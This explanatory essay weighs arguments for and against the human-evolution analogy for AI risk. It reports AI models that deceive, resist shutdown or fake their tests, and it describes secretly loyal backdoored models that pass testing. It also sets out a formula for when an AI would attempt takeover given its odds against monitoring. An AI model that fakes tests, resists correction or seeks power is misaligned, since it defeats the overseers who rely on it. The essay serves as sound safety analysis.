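5. The goals that developers intend are therefore more likely to take hold in a model than genetic fitness was to take hold in humans.

Pretraining plausibly teaches a network human concepts because they help it predict human text. Suppose a boy in a story breaks a vase and his mother asks him about it. His answer depends on whether he is honest, so a network that tracks honesty will predict the next words better and have a lower loss. The argument that post-training reuses these concepts relies on the fact that each step of gradient descent changes the network only slightly. It should take less change to link behaviour to an existing concept than to build a new one.

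Carlsmith makes this argument in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, which develops Claude. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith claims only that human concepts are more likely to end up shaping what a model wants when it has them so early in its development, not that human text rules out inhuman drives. He also points to some evidence from existing models. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often find representations that people can recognise, although he concedes that this evidence has serious selection effects. Fairly basic post-training has also produced assistants that behave well in many situations their training did not cover.

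One weakness of the argument is that human writing teaches a model about flattery and cheating as well as honesty. Suppose that people rate a model's answers to 100 questions and are mistaken about three of the questions. An honest model and a model that tries to please the raters would give the same answers to the other 97 and earn the same ratings, but the model that tries to please would earn higher ratings on those three. The ratings therefore slightly favour flattery, even if the model already had a good concept of honesty. Unlike natural selection, developers have a suitable concept to work with, but their examples have to pick it out from many similar ones.

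### Would any learner find the same categories?

Carlsmith briefly mentions that human-like concepts in a network are less surprising if they match "joints in nature", divisions that help any learner make sense of the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone who wants to know how it will affect its surroundings needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any learner with limited memory has reason to keep those quantities and ignore the rest. In the same way, very different learners might all arrive at the concept of a tree, because knowing that something is a tree lets them predict much else about it.

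Honesty may be a natural category too. How far anyone can rely on a speaker depends partly on whether she says what she believes, so any learner that deals with speakers has a use for the concept. Rudeness and fair pay seem less natural as categories, since human societies disagree about them. A model would need human text to learn what a particular society considers rude or fair.

There is some evidence that learners converge only roughly. Networks that label pictures, called image classifiers, usually agree with people about what a picture shows. But a classifier may label a photograph of a gorilla a school bus after someone alters it in ways a person would hardly notice. Carlsmith takes such errors as a sign that classifiers work in a somewhat alien way, but he thinks they are reliable enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike those they were trained on.

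Even perfect agreement with humans about categories would not have protected the apes. Humans and gorillas presumably share quite a few categories, such as food, danger and infants, but understanding what a gorilla fears only makes a hunter better at hunting it.

### Knowing human values, acting on them, and keeping to them

People who say that AI is safer because it is "trained on human data" may mean that the model knows human values, that it acts on them in familiar cases, or that it keeps to them even when it has power over people. Human text supports these three claims to very different degrees.

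Current models clearly know a great deal about human values, but knowing those values doesn't require holding them, as con artists show. When Carlsmith calls an AI's motivations human-like, he means that human-like concepts structure them. By his definition, an AI that wanted only paperclips would have human-like motivations if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. So learning human concepts early makes it easier to give an AI human values, but it does not guarantee that the AI will have them.

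Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about AI often weigh the evidence from its behaviour in familiar cases unfairly. Many of them treated Sydney, the Bing chatbot that alarmed users in early 2023 with threats and declarations of love, as a sign that alignment is hard. If an incident like that should make people more worried, a long period with few such incidents should make them at least a little less worried. He is right about the logic, though how much less worried they should be depends on how many incidents a dangerous system would have produced by now.

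He also notes that, in the cases he knew of, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons a human could follow, such as being helpful, finishing the task or playing a role. None had reasoned that the world it most preferred would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore take over. This is some evidence against the tangle of alien drives, but little evidence of safety, because recognisable motives can be dangerous too. People commit many crimes for familiar reasons, and the agent in Christiano's example was trying to finish its task when it hacked a maintainer's email to get its code accepted.

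Carlsmith has doubts of his own, and finds it quite plausible that a real understanding of today's models would show their motivations to be very strange. He bases this partly on transcripts from a study of AI scheming that OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research ran. In them, a model writes out its reasoning about whether to give a false answer, repeatedly using odd phrases about "illusions" and raising the possibility that someone is watching. The transcripts give him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind, but he considers it an open question how to interpret them.

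No model has yet been in a position to take control, so there is no direct evidence about whether models keep to human values when they have power. Human text is also a doubtful source of restraint, because nearly everyone who has abused power understood honesty and kindness, and few people would trust even a decent neighbour with unlimited control of the world. According to Carlsmith, the usual argument for expecting AI takeover applies even to an AI with perfect values, since it could do more good if it were in charge.

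For this reason, he doesn't rely on AI sharing human hopes for the future. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power, and he thinks this requires less precise concepts than sharing those hopes would. He argues that an AI might still be safe if it cared about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to lie.

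Carlsmith draws an analogy with a learner whose concept of a cat is slightly wrong. It will still recognise most pictures of cats, but if it searches for the most cat-like image possible, it may come up with something bizarre. Maximising a concept exposes its flaws much more than using it to sort cases. An AI that used schmonesty to reject options would be sorting, so small errors would matter less than in an AI that was remaking the world according to its values.

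This seems better than demanding that AI values be exactly right. But a capable AI with a long-term goal will look for plans that the filter lets through. If it refuses to lie, it may mislead people by staying silent. Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and it would arise even if the AI had a perfectly human concept of lying. A model trained on human text may also be only playing a decent person, as an actor plays a part. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, but he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power when their drives are strange.

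### Culture and the human leap

Besides values, human text contains most of what people have learned about farming, medicine, engineering and war. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) uses this fact to reject another lesson that people draw from early humans. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities across many fields, after which the methods that had kept it safe no longer work. People who expect one often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

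Pope explains the human leap by what happens to learning at death. An animal learns throughout its life, but on his account all of this learning dies with it, and only its genes carry information to the next generation. Humans found a way around this when they began to pass on knowledge through culture. He makes a rough estimate of the effect. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes

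2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates in the time that evolution makes one. Suppose that each of these gathers as much information as one evolutionary update, and that only one ten-thousandth of the total survives in culture. Culture would still accumulate information more than 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

The result depends almost entirely on the fraction of learning that is passed on. If that fraction were one in a billion, culture would add only about as much as genes do. On this account, human abilities could take off once people started passing on some of what they learned, without any sudden improvement in brains, which had been learning quickly all along.

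Pope argues that AI development has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. Developers train each model on accumulated human culture from the beginning, and they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of small ones whose results they throw away. They start each new model from scratch, but he thinks this wastes comparatively little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor were four, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Reusing everything the earlier models learned would help, but not by a factor of thousands.

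Pope concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect a leap in AI. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so its safety record gives no reason to expect other companies' cars to explode.

Pope still thinks very fast progress could happen in two ways. AIs could do AI research, producing better AIs that do more research, or they could seek out new training data, for instance by running rapid biological experiments. He expects progress by either route to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, and he expects safety methods to keep working through it. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and sees no catastrophic conflict between any of the methods and any of the advances.

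Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's account of human evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on more than genes, since their young imitate them and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same, and these neurons seem well suited to learning by imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable, and animals already had the means, it is odd that they did not evolve to do much more of it.

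Kulveit suggests that the leap may instead have started with a discovery. Culture can be seen as a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread, vary and compete across many brains, and this process may have led to fire, language and trade. To show how sudden the change could be, he imagines a world where an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits of information can cast a useful spell. The ancestor might have had plenty of capacity to pass on knowledge for ages and lacked only the spell. If human history was more like that, AI might also make a discovery that suddenly makes many others possible.

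Some of Kulveit's examples seem weak. A young beaver learns much less from a dam than a child learns from a conversation, and imitating a technique rarely teaches an animal why it works. Pope could say that animals lose most of their learning, rather than all, and keep much of his argument. But Kulveit only needs to show that the cause of the human leap is uncertain, and he does. He also questioned whether AI wastes as little learning as Pope believes. In 2023, a user could teach GPT-4 something new, but it would not retain it in the next conversation, much as an animal's learning is lost when the animal dies.

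Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected to the words "no evidence". He argued that if humans had improved slowly and steadily over millions of years and had cared mainly about spreading their genes, people would surely have found that reassuring about AI, so the actual history should be at least slightly worrying. Pope can answer that his claim is conditional. If people knew exactly why humans leapt ahead, and knew that AI lacked that cause, they would learn nothing more about AI from the history. Given Kulveit's doubts, they don't know this, so the history is still weak evidence.

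Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes look very much like culture. AIs that help to build better AIs resemble people who work out how to teach other people, and AIs that gather their own data resemble people who write textbooks for their children. If AI could match human researchers, run faster and work in many copies, he sees no reason why progress shouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. Developers had tried the eight safety methods only on models of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about far more able models.

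METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's contribution to the research was probably the main reason for the current pace, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI contributing to AI research is the first of Pope's two routes, and it is already under way. A doubling is tiny compared with the jump Pope attributes to culture, but it shows that AI progress can speed up considerably without repeating anything in human evolution.

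Whoever is right about the leap, the cultural inheritance also makes AI more capable, which the more hopeful arguments tend to leave out. Early humans built up their knowledge over many thousands of generations, whereas AI receives the results in a single training run. The text that may give a model human concepts of honesty also gives it knowledge of chemistry, military history and computer security. This helps AI catch up with people in ability, and may later help it surpass them.

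### AI as humanity's descendants

If culture explains most of what modern humans can do, then an AI made from that culture has inherited something important from them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reasoned from this idea in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's children in a cultural sense. They would carry on human knowledge and ambitions without human genes, outgrow their makers, and leave them behind as grown children leave their parents. Moravec thought people could be proud of them. He called the machines' takeover from biology a "genetic takeover", a term he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with mineral crystals and that carbon-based molecules later took over from them.

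The economist Robin Hanson defends a related view in his essays. He points out that people's biological descendants will also change, and over enough time may come to hold values that would appal anyone alive today, just as many modern habits would appal a medieval monk. He argues that people who accept such change in their great-grandchildren should explain why they find it so much worse in AI. He suspects that the fear of AI comes partly from a general fear of the future, combined with the old human habit of treating anything unfamiliar as an enemy.

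On this view, the species-displacement argument misdescribes the relationship between people and AI. Gorillas lost control to a distant relative that got none of its concepts or values from them, whereas people would be handing control to AI that had learned from human writing. AI that replaced people would be their heir, and a world run by it might still be humanity's achievement.

Hanson's point about change is fair, because nobody can freeze human values for ever. But descent does not guarantee that heirs will share their ancestors' values. Human children inherit a nature much like their parents', including the need for affection and the capacity for pain, and then spend years in their parents' care. An AI would inherit human text without that nature or care. The text also records human cruelty, so an AI trained on it could take after its worst authors.

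Having descendants also does little for those who are replaced. People whose ancestry lies mostly outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so Neanderthals have billions of living descendants, but this didn't help the last Neanderthals. Parents usually give way to their children over decades, and most die of old age. AI could displace people who are still alive, who never agreed to be succeeded and who might have wanted human children of their own to inherit the Earth.

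Hanson answers the worry about welfare by comparing people to retirees, who depend on property rights, pensions and courts rather than on the young sharing their tastes or even liking them. He has argued that it matters more for future robots to respect the law than to have human values. If AI and people lived under the same laws, people might retire comfortably while AI ran the economy. But pensioners can vote, many have children who look after them, and the young expect to be old one day. An AI would have no such reason to keep supporting retired people.

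## The case that the danger survives these differences

Yudkowsky and Soares know that people build AI and train it on human writing, but they still expect it to kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, predicts this outcome for any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". A long online supplement answers readers' objections and discusses, on several pages, how AI training differs from evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares think that some of these differences increase the danger.

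### Grown, not crafted

The developers of a language model write the program that trains it, but gradient descent sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AIs are "grown, rather than crafted". Soares writes in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI engineering is about building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, "not about comprehending minds". On this view, people have far more control over AI than apes had over early humans, but far less than a watchmaker has over a watch.

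One reader of Soares's essay found it strange to treat building networks and understanding minds as unrelated, or to think that AI research became less scientific once it had working machines to study. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives two examples of real understanding. Very deep networks used to be hard to train because the slopes that guide gradient descent changed too abruptly from one input to the next. Researchers worked this out and added connections that skip layers, which made the slopes steadier. Other researchers trained a network on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock (five hours after nine is two), then looked inside and confirmed that it had learned a proper method of modular addition.

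The pessimist in the dialogue replies that tricks like the skipped layers make training more efficient but don't show what it has produced. The modular arithmetic example is harder to dismiss, because researchers did find out what that network had learned. But they knew what correct addition looks like, and it is much less clear what they should look for in a network that really wants people to stay in charge.

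Because AI is grown, developers have to judge a model mostly by how it behaves. This does not show that its goals will be bad. Dog breeders have succeeded while knowing little about the canine brain, and Christiano's breeding analogy draws on that success. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need a reason to think that good behaviour in training is misleading.

### Drives that match only in training

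Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different drives would produce the same good behaviour. A model that wanted to help people would earn high ratings, and so would a model that wanted a certain kind of user satisfaction, or a cheerful tone in users' replies. They expect training to produce a mixture of such drives, too odd for anyone to guess in advance. The mixture would lead to helpful behaviour under typical conditions but to other behaviour when conditions changed, as human desires led less often to reproduction once people had contraception.

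In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson paraphrases the book as arguing that knowing a mind came from natural selection or from training is little help in predicting what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like sucralose, or that peacocks would like giant colourful tails.

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop. This produced bullies, because a hen can also outdo her neighbours by making them lay less. The optimist answers that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. Poultry breeders did solve the problem, by selecting whole cages of hens instead of single birds. But they could see the bullying, whereas developers can't observe a drive in a model's behaviour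 if it changes that behaviour only in situations the model has never met.

Most users of current models rarely encounter the extreme cases in which these models behave strangely. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extreme cases become normal as an AI gains more options. Nearly everything in a modern supermarket would have seemed extreme to our ancestors. A superintelligence would face unfamiliar situations all the time, partly because it could invent new options for itself, as people invented ice cream.

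They add a technical reason, which is that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. Suppose an AI has 100 units of land to divide between data centres, d, and farmland for people, f. It values a unit of data centre at 1 and a unit of farmland at 0.9, so it maximises

d + 0.9f, where d + f = 100.

An AI that cares about farmland nearly as much as about data centres still leaves no farmland, because it gains 0.1 from every unit of land it moves from farms to data centres.

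This result depends on the hundredth data centre being worth as much as the first. If extra land matters less the more of it there is, the AI might instead maximise

99 ln d + ln f,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best plan is now d = 99 and f = 1. Farmland gets only a hundredth of the weight, yet some of it survives. Carlsmith, in an appendix to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his review of the book's central argument, calls the supplement's footnote on this kind of mathematics "notably insufficient" and asks for more precision about when it applies. He is right to ask, since the two formulas look equally reasonable and have opposite consequences for the farmers.

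Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that does not depend on the formula. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe's resources on letting free people get what they want. That would still be an enormous amount, but the outcome would depend on what the AI took those words to mean. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, because they are the most numerous animals. Or it might preserve an edited version of humanity that it preferred, much as kind people might edit agonising parasites out of nature.

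Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They don't think developers would need to write out a complete list of human values, because developers could in principle point an AI at whatever people are trying to do. But they think this might take decades of work with unlimited retries, and that nobody could manage it by rushing ahead with networks they don't understand.

### An actor who stays sober

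One hopeful argument is that a model trained on human text learns concepts such as honesty early, so training can attach its behaviour to them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people is different from being like them, since nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* compares a language model to someone shut in a box who learns from trillions of examples to predict a conversation between two alien creatures. With enough practice, the person would become very good at it without turning into one of the creatures.

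Post-training doesn't reassure them either. A model does not become a sea captain by playing one on request, and they see no more reason to think that training a model to act friendly makes it kind. A model's claim to be friendly is very weak evidence, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it produced that claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an explanation of why prediction made humans kind but might not do the same for AI. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another and did so by using their own brains as a template. Someone who sees another person drop a rock on their own toe imagines the pain and winces. Empathy may have begun as a side effect of this shortcut. A neural network has no nerves for pain and, at the start of training, nothing like a human brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as something unlike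 itself. They compare the network to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood.

The comparison with an actor is weak in one respect. Actors have a character of their own before they learn a part and keep it after the play, but a language model was random numbers before it learned to predict people. The same network produces both its imitation of a sea captain and its ordinary answers. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks the simplest program that predicts human text may be only a predictor, with no further aims. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this. They do not claim that an AI is purely a role-player, and use role-playing as a simple alternative to the idea that an AI "just is whatever it talks like". Their argument is a good reason not to infer a kind character from kind words, but it does not support inferring a hidden character with other plans.

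Yudkowsky and Soares's most telling example is chatbots that encouraged users' delusions over many hours, in some cases until the users needed psychiatric care. When asked, the same models answer that encouraging a delusion is harmful and wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know why this happens. A model deep in a long conversation may lose access to what it knows about helping such people, or it may be pursuing something other than their welfare. In either case, its knowledge of what kindness requires didn't determine its behavior. That is a real worry about relying on human concepts, though people fail in a similar way when they break a promise to stop smoking.

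### The small genome and the large network

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution made people kind partly because the genome can hold so little information. Ancestral humans did better if others saw them as honest and as good friends. Genes could have achieved this by making people really care about their friends, or by making them pretend to care and know exactly when to betray someone. But knowing when to lie takes far more instructions than being fond of one's friends, and humans had to appear honest long before they were clever enough to tell which lies were safe. Real friendship was the simpler solution, and natural selection strongly favours simple solutions. Gradient descent favours them too, but much less, because it can store a vast number of separate patterns.

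A rough calculation shows the difference in room. DNA has four bases, so each takes 2 bits to record, and there are 8 bits in a byte. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which usually take 2 bytes each:

Human genome: 3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits ≈ 750 megabytes
Llama 3.1 405B: 405 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 810 gigabytes

The model's file is about 1,080 times as large as the human genome. This probably understates the gap, since much of the genome is repetitive and only some of the rest affects the brain.

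Evolution also learns slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that it gains a handful of bits per generation. In the Siberian fox experiment, for example, choosing one male in 20 conveys about 4.3 bits, because 2 to the power of 4.3 is roughly 20. The count is crude, since breeding shuffles many genes at once. Still, each batch of training text yields a slope for every one of the 405 billion numbers.

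These figures support the claim that genes could not hold a separate rule for every social situation, but they do not show that a network will use its extra room for deceit. For one thing, a genome is only the starting point for a mind. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, a couple of hundred times as many as Llama has adjustable numbers, and experience changes them throughout life. If the genome corresponds to the training program, as Pope argued, and the brain's connections to the trained network, then the human has more room than the model.

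A large network may also leave much of its capacity unused. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* cites a common explanation of why neural networks can handle new examples, which is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 40 per parameter, so the model could not simply store the text and had to find regularities in it.

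The most important limit is that a network learns exceptions only if training rewards them. Suppose that "never lie" takes one rule, and that a list of the occasions when lying is advantageous takes 500. A genome with room for 50 rules can hold the first rule but not the list. A network with room for 50,000 could learn the list, but if graders caught every lie, following any item on it would reduce the network's reward. If they missed some lies, the network could learn exactly which ones they miss. The extra room therefore makes the outcome depend more on the quality of the grading.

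Critics of the evolution argument draw the opposite conclusion from the same bottleneck, arguing that developers can instil goals that no genome could specify. Both sides can be right, because training can pass on more information than a genome can, but it passes on whatever it rewards, including mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that a model like Llama 3.1 405B is an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with a good deal of coordination between them. The model has 126 layers, each of which performs about four operations in sequence, so it takes about 500 steps to produce each token. It does billions of calculations in parallel, but no chain of reasoning can be longer than those 500 steps unless the model writes something down and reads it back. If the guess is right, the model's friendliness may be a large set of habits instead of a single trait. But the guess is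 about models from 2024. Newer ones write out long chains of reasoning, and by August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares found them less shallow.

They doubt that anyone could reproduce human values by recreating human conditions. Even evolution, they think, would almost certainly not produce the same values twice, and most evolved animals lack human kindness anyway. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. This is a good reply to anyone who expects kindness to come with intelligence. It also supports LeCun and Zador, because if friendship was an accident of primate history, so was the love of rank, and AI has no more reason to inherit one than the other. The remaining danger comes from instrumental reasons to gather power, which do not depend on ancestry.

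### An analogy used only for doom

Some critics object to the evolution comparison altogether. When the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* promises empirical evidence and brings up human evolution, the optimist says she had hoped for evidence about AI, "not the same analogy to an unrelated field". The critics argue that a good model of how networks learn should help explain ordinary facts about them, such as why one version of gradient descent works better than another. Brain research has inspired several advances in AI, including the design of networks that recognise images. The critics can think of no comparable advance that came from treating natural selection as a model of gradient descent, and they distrust an analogy that people use mainly to predict catastrophe.

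Defenders have drawn parallels between neural networks and living things. A network that learns a new task often loses its skill at an old one, much as fish in dark caves lose their eyes. A network can fit its training data so closely that it fails elsewhere, and a species can fit its habitat so closely that it dies out when the habitat changes. Networks that have learned to withstand trick inputs tend to do slightly worse on ordinary ones, and bacteria that resist antibiotics tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotics are present. But people noticed most of these parallels after they knew the facts about networks, so a specialist would learn little from them.

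The critics seem right that evolution is a poor guide to the details of training. Humans are still a clear case of a creature that doesn't want what selection favoured, but one case can't support a forecast that the same thing will happen nearly every time, or that the result will be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against general biological analogies for AI and recommend using narrow ones with care. Their near-certainty must rest on other grounds, mainly their view of what happens when a very capable mind has slightly wrong goals.

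### How exact an AI's motives have to be

Carlsmith, who suspects that present models have strange motives, accepts more of this case than most critics do. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would create a world worthless to people, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so good that it can safely run the future without human correction, from a corrigible one, whose values are imperfect but which doesn't take over. A sovereign would have to be right about nearly everything, while a corrigible AI has to refuse one broad class of actions in the situations it actually meets.

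Carlsmith's main criticism of the book is that it skips a step. Strange motives imply that an AI will behave strangely in some possible situations, but not that it will try to seize power in the situations where it could. He points out that writers on AI risk have argued at length that human values are fragile, meaning that a small error in them ruins the outcome. He knows of no similar argument that the refusal to seize power is fragile, and Yudkowsky and Soares need one.

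They argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always have a use for more matter and energy. The arithmetic supports this if there are enough preferences. With 50 independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being impossible to fully satisfy, the chance of at least one such preference is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Carlsmith questions whether an AI must have so many motives. His more important objection is that wanting more resources is only one consideration among several, and the AI might also dislike seizing power or fear what would happen if it failed.

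A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Let G be what the AI would gain from a successful takeover, compared with its best permitted option. Let L be what it would lose by failing, p its chance of success, and R its reluctance to do such a thing at all. It attempts a takeover if

pG − (1 − p)L − R > 0.

Suppose G and L are both 10 and R is 3. At even odds the sum is −3, so the AI leaves people in charge. It would rebel only if its chance of success rose above 65%. Although its reluctance is fairly weak and its ambition fairly strong, it is safe as long as people keep its chance of success below that level, for example by restricting its access to computers and watching what it does.

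As p approaches 1, the fear of failure drops out of the formula. The same AI now gains 7 by taking over, and only a reluctance greater than 10 would stop it. Carlsmith says Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume this case, in which taking over is effectively "free". That assumption suits their book, which is about superintelligence. Carlsmith is thinking mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, which could do useful safety research before anyone built something stronger.

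Carlsmith advises against making R so large that it becomes an absolute prohibition, because an AI that could never accept the slightest risk of breaking a rule would be too timid to be of much use. The reluctance has to be strong enough to outweigh every real temptation but weak enough to let the AI work. He also wants it to apply to the AI's current action. An AI that tried to maximise its obedience over its whole lifetime would have a reason to resist being switched off, so that it could go on obeying, whereas one that considered only whether its current action follows its instructions would let people switch it off.

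Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. Its good record may come from drives unrelated to kindness, which could produce different behavior once it has more options. They agree that a willingness to accept correction matters more than perfect values, but they say this willingness requires "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities". Like Russell's coffee robot, a mind that is good at getting results has a reason to resist correction, and they expect the injury to become harder to maintain as the mind grows more capable.

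A commenter on Carlsmith's essay develops this answer. People keep to moral rules partly because they like to think of themselves as decent, so the rules are close to what they most want. Developers mainly train AI to get results. The commenter therefore expects an AI's rules to conflict with its underlying goals, and a clever enough AI to find loopholes in them. Carlsmith agrees that the tension is real, since he expects people to want some AIs that work hard towards distant results, but he treats it as a different problem from the strangeness the book emphasises.

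The dispute is partly about how precisely an AI's goals must be specified for humans to survive. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* imagines that a survivable future requires 100 bits of information about those goals. Each bit halves the range of possibilities, so a random guess would succeed about once in 2^100 tries. If research on present models supplied 20 of those bits, the chance would still be negligible, at one in 2^80. But if specifying an AI that refuses to seize power took only ten bits, the same 20 would be more than enough. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The optimist suspects that less precision is needed, and asks how much it would matter if someone recovered only a close approximation of a lost Shakespeare play.

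The rest of the dispute is about how far anyone can extrapolate from present models. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well they follow instructions in situations outside their training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to fail because a superintelligence would constantly face radically new situations. Carlsmith replies that new abilities and new opportunities need not arrive together. Developers could raise an AI's intelligence only while it has no real chance of going rogue, then train and test it at that fixed level before trusting it with anything dangerous. It would still have to behave well the first time it had a real opportunity to go rogue, but it wouldn't be much more intelligent than when it was last tested. This plan requires competing companies to be patient and graders to be able to judge work better than their own.

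Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over, because AIs might start modifying themselves or a breakthrough might replace today's methods with very different ones. The warning is sensible, but it weakens their own evidence as much as Carlsmith's. If the good behaviour of present models is weak evidence about superintelligence, so is the misbehaviour listed in the supplement, such as that of a coding model that faked its tests, apologised and did it again. Without that evidence, their case rests on theory, which gives more support to the view that things could easily go wrong than to the view that they almost certainly will.

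Carlsmith himself has little optimism left once AIs are smarter than people, and he hopes that earlier AIs will help find a better method first. So he and they disagree most about whether, before that point, there will be AIs capable enough to do this research but still weak enough for people to survive their mistakes.

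## The case that the differences change how people could lose control

Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly about disasters in which an AI seizes power against its builders' wishes. Other writers think people could lose control even if no AI does this. On their view, each of the three differences between AI and early humans does protect against one failure, but makes another possible.

| Difference | Failure it makes less likely | Failure it makes more likely |
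|---|---|---|
| People design AI | A rival emerges that nobody noticed or had a chance to shape | A few people build AI that serves only them, and use it to take power |
| AI learns from human text | AI thinks in concepts that people can't recognise | AI picks up human faults, or adopts human arguments for abandoning human values |
| AI depends on people | AI suddenly wipes out the people who keep it running | People lose influence slowly, as AI takes over the work that made them necessary |

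Nobody has measured how far the failures in the last column offset the protection in the middle one.

### Power for whoever designs the AI

Apes could hardly have noticed that a branch of their family was becoming dangerous, because the change took millions of years. AI developers decide when to train a model, and they usually test it before they release it. They can miss a great deal, and people outside the company may not know the model exists, but someone will probably have looked at a dangerous AI before it appears.

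The same control over design could help a would-be dictator, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. If AI could do their jobs, a small group might take power with little help from other people.

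Suppose a plot needs 20 people in key positions, and each has an 80% chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If AI fills 17 of the positions, the plotters need only three people, and the chance rises to 0.8^3, or about 51%. The 1% figure is probably too low, because officers often join a coup once it seems to be winning. But the plotters still gain from every person they no longer have to persuade.

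The AI would have to obey the plotters rather than the law. This could happen openly if a company or government let a few leaders control its most capable systems while nobody else had anything comparable. A developer might also secretly train a model to serve one person at a decisive moment but otherwise behave normally, and an army might then buy the model without knowing this. Ordinary tests could easily miss the hidden loyalty if the model never showed it during testing. If the model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

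No ape could have used early humans like this against other apes. A coup of this kind would leave a few humans in charge, but they might not stay in charge. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could then take the power for itself. The discussion also includes a more hopeful view, that an AI that captured a country and handed it to the person who gave the order would have shown that alignment was working. That would be some evidence of alignment, but it would do little to help the rest of the country.

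### Human faults and human arguments

An AI that learns human concepts from human text may also learn some of the worst human attitudes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question the common assumption that AI should do what humans prefer. They write that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it".

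They are concerned with values that people may hold only because of how humans evolved. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats a moral value in the same way:

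1. Natural selection did a lot to shape this value.
2. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, whether or not it is morally right.
3. So the fact that people hold the value is no reason to think it correct.

Philosophers have used such arguments against the desire for retribution and the belief that animals matter less than humans. Dale and Saad also discuss the habit of favouring one's own group.

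Human writing records in detail how humans treat less intelligent species. An AI could learn from it that the interests of less intelligent creatures count for less, and could apply that belief to humans once it had surpassed them in intelligence. This could turn out badly for people even though the AI's values would still be human ones. Experiments are needed to find out how far models absorb attitudes like this.

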